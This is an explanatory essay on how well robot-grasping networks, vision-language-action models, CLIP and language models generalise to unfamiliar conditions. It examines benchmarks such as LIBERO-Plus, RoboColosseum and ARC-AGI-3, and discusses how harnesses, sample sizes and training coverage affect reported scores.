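Levine's team collected about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, using between 6 and 14 robots at a time. At first the robots moved at random and picked something up in 10–30% of attempts. Later they used the latest version of the network, which the team retrained four times during the collection. The robots labelled their own attempts by photographing the bin before and after dropping whatever they were holding, to see whether anything had landed there.

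The robots' cameras sat at slightly different angles, and their gripper fingers wore down unevenly. This variety was useful because no fixed rule linking a point in the picture to a place in the bin would have worked on every robot.

The robot was tested on objects that were absent from its training data. It failed in 20 of 100 attempts when it put each object back after lifting it. When it had to empty the bin, it failed in 17.5% of the first 30 attempts, averaged over four runs. A second version, trained on the same data, chose a grasp from one picture and then moved without looking again. It failed 43% of the time in the first test and 33.7% in the second. Repeated feedback let the first version correct its errors, which can build up when a network controls a machine.

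The new objects included staplers, tape dispensers and sticky notes. The training objects were also household and office items, and the robots, bins and cameras were of the same kind, so the result is good evidence about new objects of familiar kinds. Levine and colleagues warned that their method probably wouldn't work well on shelves or in narrow spaces, because every training grasp took place on a flat surface. They also warned that it wouldn't readily transfer to a very different robot.

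### Learning from the consequences

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used reinforcement learning so that the network would also value movements that only pay off later. Their network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the score the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. In simplified form, training moves this estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

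where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot earns 1 for lifting an object and loses 0.05 for each step it takes. An action that lifts nothing can still get a high value if it leads somewhere useful. In one test, the robot knocked over a ketchup bottle, which made it easier to grip.

Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a network on 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robots on about 1,000 objects. With these recordings alone, the network succeeded in 87% of attempts on new objects. The robots then made another 28,000 attempts using the current network while it was still training, and success rose to 96%. The researchers suggest that the network could now find and correct movements it had rated too highly. DAgger works for a similar reason, since it also collects data in situations the learner reaches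 by itself, but it needs an expert to provide the correct actions, whereas a robot can check for itself whether it has grasped an object.

The 96% comes from seven robots that made 102 attempts each and put each object back after picking it up. When one robot had to empty a bin of 28 new objects, it succeeded in 88% of the first 20 attempts but 76% of the first 30. The last few objects were usually very small and often stuck in a corner. The 2016 method, retested in the same study, scored 78% when objects were put back and 72% over 30 attempts at emptying the bin. The gap between the methods was 18 points when objects were put back and 4 points over the 30 attempts at emptying the bin.

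Again, only the objects were new. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) reports that QT-Opt reached 70% after training for a completely different robot with other objects. That test allowed six attempts at six objects, and the training used only recorded data, so we can't attribute the difference from 96% to the change of robot.

### Changing everything except the task

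Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) came closer to a proper transfer test in *Never Stop Learning*. They took a QT-Opt network that scored 96% on new objects, picked six of the harder objects, and changed the test conditions in several ways, making each kind of change more severe until the network's performance fell.

| Change | Success | Milder version with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (six hard objects) | 86% | |
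| Checkerboard glued to the bottom of the workspace | 50% | A new plain colour or a shinier surface |
| Very bright halogen lamp from the side | 31% | Ordinary household lamps |
| Gripper 1 cm longer, narrower and stiffer | 76% | not reported |
| Gripper moved 10 cm sideways | 47% | Up to 5 cm sideways |
| Fully transparent bottles | 49% | Bottles with labels (98%) |

When the gripper was 5 cm out of place, the network's success rate did not measurably fall, but at 10 cm it almost halved, which is close to what engineers call brittleness. On the checkerboard, the robot often tried to pick up the edges of the squares.

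The team looked for changes that caused failure, so the table doesn't show how often failures would occur in an ordinary warehouse. The 10-point drop for the longer gripper could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 8 points with 50 attempts in each condition. The other drops are too large to be explained by chance.

Grasping was still possible in the altered scenes. After extra training on up to 800 attempts in the new conditions, the best networks scored 98% with the displaced gripper and 90% on the checkerboard, but only 66% on the transparent bottles and 63% under the lamp. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of six networks trained on different amounts of data.

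Dim light can also make grasping less reliable. *Multi-modal Transfer Learning for Grasping Transparent and Specular Objects* (2020) tested a network trained with slight variations in lighting. Its success rate on transparent objects was 81% under extra lamps and 52% in a dim room, where it sometimes aimed at shadows. The margins on both figures are wide (12 and 18 points either way), and the paper notes that such dim light would not normally occur in a factory bin.

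### Grasps that never happened

Months of robot time are expensive, so other teams have trained grasping networks in simulators. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) generated 6.7 million examples from thousands of 3D models in random poses on a virtual table. It used a formula from mechanics to calculate how well each grasp should hold, and trained a network to predict this from a depth image, which records distances instead of colours. Using depth presumably helped the network work in the real world, because the colours and patterns of real objects hardly affect a depth image. But Julian and colleagues point out that depth sensors generally give unreliable readings for transparent bottles.

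A real robot using this network picked up eight known objects, chosen for their awkward shapes, 93% of the time. The team then tried 40 new household objects, some of which could bend or had moving parts. These differed more from the training data than the new objects in the Google experiments did, because they were real and the network had trained only on simulated objects. The network rated 69 grasps as robust, and 68 of them worked.

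The 99% figure is precision, which differs from success rate because it counts only the grasps that the network rated as likely to succeed. If the network found no such grasp on an object, that object didn't lower the score. Precision is the right measure for a robot that can pass a difficult object to a person, but it doesn't show how many objects the robot can handle alone.

### The gap between simulation and reality

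A simulator differs from the real world in two main ways. Its images look different, because real cameras have noise and real surfaces have scratches and reflections. Its physics is approximate, especially for friction and soft objects. A network can learn to depend on either kind of flaw, since the simulator reproduces it in every example.

Engineers can reduce the gap by making the simulator more accurate. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, showed that making its pictures more varied can work even if they look unrealistic. Their method, domain randomisation, goes roughly like this:

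1. Build a simulated version of the workspace. In practice, engineers usually calibrate it against the real one, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains.
2. Choose properties that shouldn't affect the answer, such as surface textures and lighting, and a range for each.
3. For every training picture, place the object somewhere and draw new values for those properties. The simulator knows the object's position, so the label costs nothing.
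4. Train the network to predict the position from the picture.
5. Run the network on real camera images with no further training.

Tobin's team hoped that, with enough variety in training, the network would process a real photograph as just one more variation. Although it had never trained on a real image, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, and a robot used its output to grasp objects in clutter. An error of that size could make a gripper miss a pen, though it matters little for a large box.

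*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the reasoning in symbols. Let $x$ be what matters, here the object's position, let $e$ be what doesn't, and let $o(x,e)$ be the resulting picture. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(f(o(x,e)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The simulator draws $e$ independently of the right answer $y$, so no texture predicts where the object is, and the network can't lower its average loss by relying on texture. For the same reason, classifiers relied more on shape when they were trained on ImageNet images repainted in random styles.

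The method covers only the properties that somebody chose to vary, over the range they chose. If every simulated camera stands in the same place, the network gets no practice with other views. Data augmentation, a related technique that alters finished pictures, is even more limited. It can darken an image, but it can't show what was behind a box, which a simulator can do by moving the camera.

Varying physical properties such as friction in a simulator raises another difficulty, because these properties often affect what the robot should do. A slippery jar needs a firmer grip than a rough one, but the two may look identical in a single picture, so a network that receives only that picture has to choose a compromise grip. A network with memory can do better, because it can use the jar's first slight slip to adjust. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* mentions several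 projects that gave their networks memory.

### One network for many tasks

The newer vision-language-action models, or VLAs, take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and output the robot's movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. They hope that a network already trained on many pictures of bowls and stoves will need fewer demonstrations and work better in new kitchens.

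Many VLA developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test uses the same tasks, objects, rooms and instructions as the training demonstrations, with only tiny changes in where the objects start. *RoboLab* (2026) also describes the training and test environments as often nearly identical. A 95% score on LIBERO therefore mostly measures how well a model handles situations very similar to its training data.

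*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the LIBERO tasks, changing seven things about the tasks one at a time. The table shows five of the models, and its last row gives the average drop across all ten, calculated from the published scores.

| Success (%) | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose of arm | Image noise | Object layout | Lighting | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
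| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| Average drop, ten models | | 62 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 23 |

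Moving the camera and starting the arm in a different pose hurt performance the most. Both change how the network's input relates to the movement it should make, while a new tabletop does not. A camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot when the main camera moved, probably because the wrist camera travels with the gripper and its view stays much the same.

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, which is fair for some of them. In some tests they turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but in others they swung it up to 75 degrees around the scene or moved it twice as far away. A home user might cause changes that large by putting the robot on a different shelf, though a robot company that bolted its camera to a frame would never encounter them.

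The effects also got worse in combination. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each change removed a fixed share of the successes regardless of the other, we would have

$$s_{11}=\frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

If two changes to a robot's surroundings each reduce its success rate by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time with no change and 60% with either change alone should succeed 40% of the time with both. In 2,000 trials per combination, the robot-control model OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this rule predicts. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a robot seem more reliable than it will be in a place where the camera, the lighting and the table are all different.

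### Memorised movements and ignored instructions

Several of these tests suggest that the models had learned which movement goes with which scene. Zhou and colleagues told a robot to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on empty space. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movement as before.

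The first two results are weaker than they sound, because the demonstrations presumably never included an impossible instruction, so nothing in training taught the network to do nothing. Moving the bottle is a fairer test, because the task can still be done. Even after small displacements, the gripper went towards the bottle's old position. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units away, and the newer π0.5 never succeeded beyond about 0.4.

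The models relied too much on where things had been in training, but they evidently also used their cameras to guide the arm rather than replaying movements blindly. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, the success rate fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the main camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time.

The clearest evidence that robots can ignore instructions comes from tests that change the target object. Fei's team took scenes in which a model had learned to pick up alphabet soup and told it to pick up the nearby tomato sauce instead. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT also did about as well without an instruction as with one. If each training scene comes with only one instruction, a model can identify the task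 from the picture alone, so it doesn't need to learn to use the words.

Fei and colleagues exaggerate when they say that almost all the models ignore language. Rewording the instructions lowered π0's success rate by 33 points and OpenVLA's by 50, which would not have happened if those models ignored the words. OpenVLA-OFT did much worse on the longer tasks without instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* also overgeneralizes in its main claim, that success collapses from over 90% to 0.0%. When the objects were moved, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials on one group of tasks, while the two older models scored zero.

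Models have also improved since 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports overall success rates on LIBERO-Plus of 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5, after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations. Its model scored 96.2% with changed starting poses, one of the two changes that had lowered success rates the most a year earlier. According to the paper, new camera positions and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult. The developers ran this test themselves, and success on a public benchmark can partly come from tuning models to suit it.

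### Unseen homes

Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in real homes. According to *π0.5* (2025), the training data included about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes, recordings of other robots in homes and laboratories, and pictures and text from the web. The team then took the robots to three homes absent from the training data and asked them to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. Some of these jobs took two to five minutes. The paper reports consistent success in all three homes.

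Its comparison in mock kitchens and bedrooms is more informative. The team trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training examples the same. Performance generally improved with more locations. A version trained on data from the test rooms themselves did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations, so by that measure, the unfamiliar rooms had almost no effect on the latter's performance. *WILDS* also recommends comparing against a model trained on data from the test setting.

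Each task had only ten trials, and the score was the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. The developer also chose the tasks, which resembled the training tasks. The experiment shows that a robot can do familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms, which LIBERO-trained models gave little reason to expect, but not how well it would do chores unlike those in its training.

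### Tests by outsiders in 2026

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, ran a much harder test between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Paid operators took robots to 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories, and made up tasks with whatever objects were there. Two AI systems attempted the same task from the same starting arrangement, and the operator didn't know which was which. The team made 5,699 such comparisons with five VLAs, including π0.5, and three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

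No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories, which included stacking, opening and closing, and handling cloth. Success averaged 30.7% on the tasks that operators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. The general-purpose models did about as well as the VLAs. In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose models made more progress 394 times and less progress 265 times, and the rest were ties.

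The same VLAs did far better when they were first trained on the test tasks. The team recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, on the same robot and at the same site as the later test, and trained each VLA on them. π0.5 then completed 93.6% of its attempts on a two-armed robot and 84% on a single research-grade arm. On a humanoid robot, however, no model ever completed any of the five tasks.

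We can't attribute the whole gap between 13% and 93.6% to unfamiliar surroundings, because the set tasks differed from the ones the operators invented and may have been easier. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested twelve models on humanoid robots and also found low scores in unseen scenes, where the best average was 15.5%. The model that scored highest on unseen tasks reached 25.2% on them, compared with 80.2% on familiar tasks.

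These results are compatible with those from Physical Intelligence. Its robots did a few familiar chores in new rooms, and their training data included robots of the same kind doing similar chores in about 100 other homes. *RoboColosseum* changed the task, the objects and the place together, used different robots, and counted only completed tasks as successes. On present evidence, a VLA can use a practised skill in a new room if its training covered enough rooms, but it usually fails at a new task devised by an outsider.

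### How to read a success rate

Suppose a company reports that its robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, or 90%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives 77% to 103%, and the upper limit is impossible. For small samples, the Wilson interval is better. With $n$ attempts, an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

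If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 70% to 97% (Wilson method). It might fail once in 33 attempts or almost once in three. With 180 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to 85% to 93%.

Small samples make comparisons even harder. Suppose a rival robot succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the two robots were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 24% of the time.

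The interval also assumes that the attempts are a random sample of the cases we care about, and twenty attempts on one mug don't meet that assumption. Julian and colleagues' network scored 96% on a full set of test objects but 86% on six of the harder ones, with the same robot in the same room. It therefore helps to know who chose the objects, whether they resembled the training objects, and whether the robot put each object back after grasping it, which would let it pick the easy ones repeatedly.

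No one can test every combination of conditions, since seven factors with five settings each make 78,125 combinations. Tests on real robots are also slow, and the person running them can bias the results. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore proposes a statistical method for choosing the most informative combinations to try.

Measured performance also depends on what the tester counts. In *RoboColosseum*, the model GR00T N1.7 met 68% of the criteria on average in a drawer task but completed the task in only 4% of its attempts. A high success rate per grasp can also mean a low success rate for a whole task. At 90% per grasp, with independent attempts and no second tries, a robot would clear ten dishes without a failure only about 35% of the time.

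Developers who test their own robots can decide, often without meaning to, which attempts count as practice and whether a dropped cup was the robot's fault. Using an outside operator who doesn't know which model is running removes much of this freedom, but not every advantage. For two of the robots in *RoboColosseum*'s unpractised test, the VLAs had trained on data from the project behind MolmoAct2. MolmoAct2 also had the best relative scores of the VLAs in all six categories. The project's lead author also appears to be on the *RoboColosseum* team.

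## Does training on far more data remove the problem?

Training in many homes helped Physical Intelligence's robots work in new ones. Developers of image and language models have gone much further, training on a large part of the public web. Their models do far better on the older transfer tests, but researchers disagree about why. The reason affects how well we should expect a model to handle inputs that really are unlike its training data.

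### Two explanations for the same improvement

One explanation is that varied data makes a network learn more general features. If the training pictures show dogs on grass, on sofas and in cartoons, neither grass nor fur predicts "dog" in every picture, so the network is more likely to learn the shape. The other explanation, *coverage*, is that the network still depends just as much on resemblance to its training data, but a larger dataset leaves fewer cases outside it.

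Let $c$ be the share of deployment cases that resemble something in the training data, $e_{\text{in}}$ the error rate on those cases, and $e_{\text{out}}$ the error rate on the rest. Then

$$R_Q=c\,e_{\text{in}}+(1-c)\,e_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a network's error rate is 10% on covered cases and 60% on uncovered ones ($e_{\text{out}}$), and that 20% of cases are covered. The overall error is 50%. More data could reduce it to 20% either by raising coverage to 80% or by lowering $e_{\text{out}}$ to 22.5% with coverage unchanged. The two resulting networks would get the same ordinary test score, but a researcher could tell them apart by retraining without any data that resembles the test cases. The error would then be 60% if coverage explained the gain and 22.5% if general features did.

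The explanations also differ on what more data would achieve. Suppose the $k$-th most common kind of situation has a frequency proportional to $1/k^a$, with $a$ above 1. A training set of $n$ examples usually includes the kinds that occur more often than once in $n$, and the combined frequency of all the others shrinks roughly as $n^{-(a-1)/a}$. If $a=2$, a hundred times as much data makes this missing share ten times smaller. If $a=1.25$, the share becomes only about 2.5 times smaller. If more data helps only by covering more situations, it would therefore reduce failures without removing them, and the reduction would be slow if rare situations are numerous. If the network also learns general features, errors on the missing situations fall as well. Choosing new sources of data can work faster than collecting more of the same.

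Training on a wider range of situations can also help a network handle ones it hasn't seen. Domain randomisation, for example, varies textures widely during training so that the network doesn't rely on any particular one. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far beyond its training data a network's skill extends.

### CLIP and its 400 million captions

The clearest evidence on images comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million pictures from the web, each with its caption. CLIP contains two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Each training step takes $N$ pictures with their captions and calculates the similarity $s_{ij}$ between picture $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for picture $i$ is

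$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the picture matches its own caption much better than it matches the others. A second term does the same for each caption. To classify a photograph, the team wrote a caption such as "a photo of a school bus" for every class and picked the best match, so CLIP needed no training on ImageNet's labels.

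The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as an ordinary ResNet-101. On ImageNetV2 it scored 70.1%, compared with 64.3% for the ResNet. On ObjectNet the scores were 72.3% for CLIP and 32.6% for the ResNet, and on a set of sketches they were 60.2% and 25.2%. Since both models had the same ImageNet accuracy, these gaps are roughly CLIP's gain in effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what the ImageNet score predicts. The 5.8-point gain on ImageNetV2 is more than twice the 2.1 points that Taori and colleagues had reported for a network trained on extra ImageNet classes.

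CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They recovered the original Flickr text for more than 460,000 ImageNet pictures and trained a CLIP model on those pairs. This model was no more robust than a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way, which suggests that neither language nor CLIP's loss function made CLIP more robust. They concluded that the diversity of the training pictures was the main cause.

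A model trained on diverse data might recognize sketches because it learned general features, or because its training data contained many sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and deleted the ones that resembled the test pictures more closely than anything in ImageNet does. CLIP models trained on the rest did slightly worse on some tests but were still far more robust overall than ImageNet networks with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, so close lookalikes can't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

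Deleting the nearest sketches still leaves many others. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed whole styles from the training data for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They sorted LAION pictures into photographs and "renditions" (such as drawings and paintings) and trained CLIP models on only one kind. This time, much of the advantage on the missing style disappeared. The team concluded that web-scale training had created an illusion of out-of-distribution generalization.

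"Illusion" seems to me too strong a word for the results of both experiments together. A model that recognises a sketch of a teapot without a similar sketch in its training data has learned something general about sketches. But it mostly hasn't learned to generalise from photographs to sketches without seeing any sketches in training. Coverage therefore explains the results poorly if "covered" means that the training data include a near-duplicate, and much better if it means that they include the same style.

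### Altered questions for language models

The same issue arose with language models and school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 word problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, with drops of several points for some small models and less than one point for GPT-4o. The drops were much larger when the team added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, lost about 17 points.

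The team also emphasised how much scores varied between versions, but chance could explain this. A model that gets 80% of 100 questions right has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 sets could easily be 18 points apart. The errors caused by irrelevant remarks are better evidence, although a pupil who expects every number in a school problem to matter might make the same mistake.

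*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems and changed them so that the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points, and some models still applied the original method. Changing the method can also make a problem harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

These models are now old, but a newer one still lost accuracy after a much smaller change. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With a single typo in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning often mentioned the typos.

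Neither explanation fits this well, because the web is full of misspelled text. Exam questions with typos may still be rare, though, so a model could have been trained on both exam questions and typos without seeing them together. It is also odd that GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when 5% of the words had typos and only another 6 when 75% did. Perhaps one misspelled word causes most of the loss, but the clean and altered tests may also have differed in some other way.

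Unsolved research problems are a much harder test of the idea that models only repeat what they have read. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. If nobody had published a proof, the model could not have memorised one. It could still have combined familiar techniques, and developers train models heavily on mathematics. The same model did badly on a set of simple puzzle games.

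### A test made of unfamiliar games

Those games make up ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize released in March 2026. Its two predecessors were sets of static puzzles where the solver works out a rule from example grids. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no preparation solved all 135, but no leading AI model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best score at launch was 0.37%, and ARC Prize later revised the top figure to about 0.5%.

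The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players:

$$\text{level score}=\min\!\left(1,\Big(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1% for the level. ARC Prize also planned to stop a model at five times the human count, so any solved level would score at least 4%. With that limit, a model with an overall score of 0.5% can have solved at most an eighth of the levels, after weighting later levels more heavily. The launch models therefore mostly failed levels outright rather than solving them slowly.

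The human figure of 100% means that people solved every game, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100% under this formula, because the baseline is a player near the top of the group.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking a new game for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. It had evidently learned a lot about games but applied the wrong part of that knowledge.

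### What the two scores of GPT-6 Astra measure

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes each game screen to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

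The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra plays when it has to write down whatever it will need later. It doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the levels. A model would get the same score if it solved every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, because $1/1.26^2\approx0.63$, or if it matched the baseline on levels that carry 62.7% of the weight and failed the rest.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored above 98% at both. This suggests that Astra could work out the games, but that between moves it lost some of what it had worked out when using the Standard harness.

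An earlier model showed a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported 38.3% with the reasoning kept. (OpenAI claimed a tripling in its own headline, but this is nearly a fivefold rise, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.) François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports them. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

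His distinction seems right. People remember their earlier moves, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. Comparing companies still requires a common setup, and the Standard score is better for that. A harness with built-in knowledge is different, because it may not help on unfamiliar games. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-written harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

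None of this shows whether Astra's training included many similar games. Both of its scores come from the same weights, so both would be higher if it did.

### Can a public test stay novel?

ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores hidden. Lukas Donkers, who works there, told Push to Talk (*To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*) that if those games leaked, developers could train on them. ARC Prize wrote in its announcement of the first milestone prize that the games can't be memorised because they are hidden. But a developer could still build thousands of other games with the same format, controls and kinds of rule, and train on those. The CLIP experiments had the same weakness, because they removed similar sketches but left other sketches in the training data.

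Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, started an argument about whether more training data removes the problem. It scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's puzzles, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the puzzle format became public. Anthropic has not explained the gain. ARC Prize credited better reasoning, and noted that Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

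Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, which was not statistically different from two rivals' scores. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from similar games, though he couldn't determine from his test what data Anthropic used.

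Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

The scoring formula may exaggerate the contrast. If a model goes from using four times as many actions as a human to using twice as many, its score for the level rises from 6.25% to 25%. A test that only counted solved games would show no change. Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before, so the formula doesn't explain the whole contrast, but the sizes of the two gains aren't directly comparable.

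Entrants in ARC Prize's own competition built systems specifically for its tests, which ran without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%. The runner-up, Yi-Chia Chen, finished 1.4 points behind with open-source AI, as her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms. These scores can't be compared exactly with Astra's, but they show that a system built for this kind of game can do well on games it has not seen before, so a high score is not enough to establish general ability.

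### Scores after September

Within about two months of Astra's release, three companies had models that scored close to the maximum. The table shows some of the official scores ARC Prize had listed by 20 November 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
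| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The official list doesn't include the harness used. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with the Provider Adapter but 70.3% with the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon, a sister model of Carbon, scored 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. The highest score with the Standard harness was 81.2%, by Fable 5.2. Models therefore still had room to improve on the Standard harness, and progress since September was more modest than the official list suggests.

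In the middle rows, Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored nearly the same as each other on both older tests but 70 points apart on the new one. ARC Prize designed all three tests to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. If the older scores had measured a general ability to do this, they should have predicted the new scores better. Part of the gap may come from different harnesses, and the games in the new test also require exploration and memory, which the static puzzles in the older tests don't.

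### General ability or wider coverage?

Kamradt, who had defended Opus 5, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in how well models handle unfamiliar games and how efficiently they learn them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who suggested that people may later date artificial general intelligence to about this model. But ARC Prize says that saturating the test doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not.

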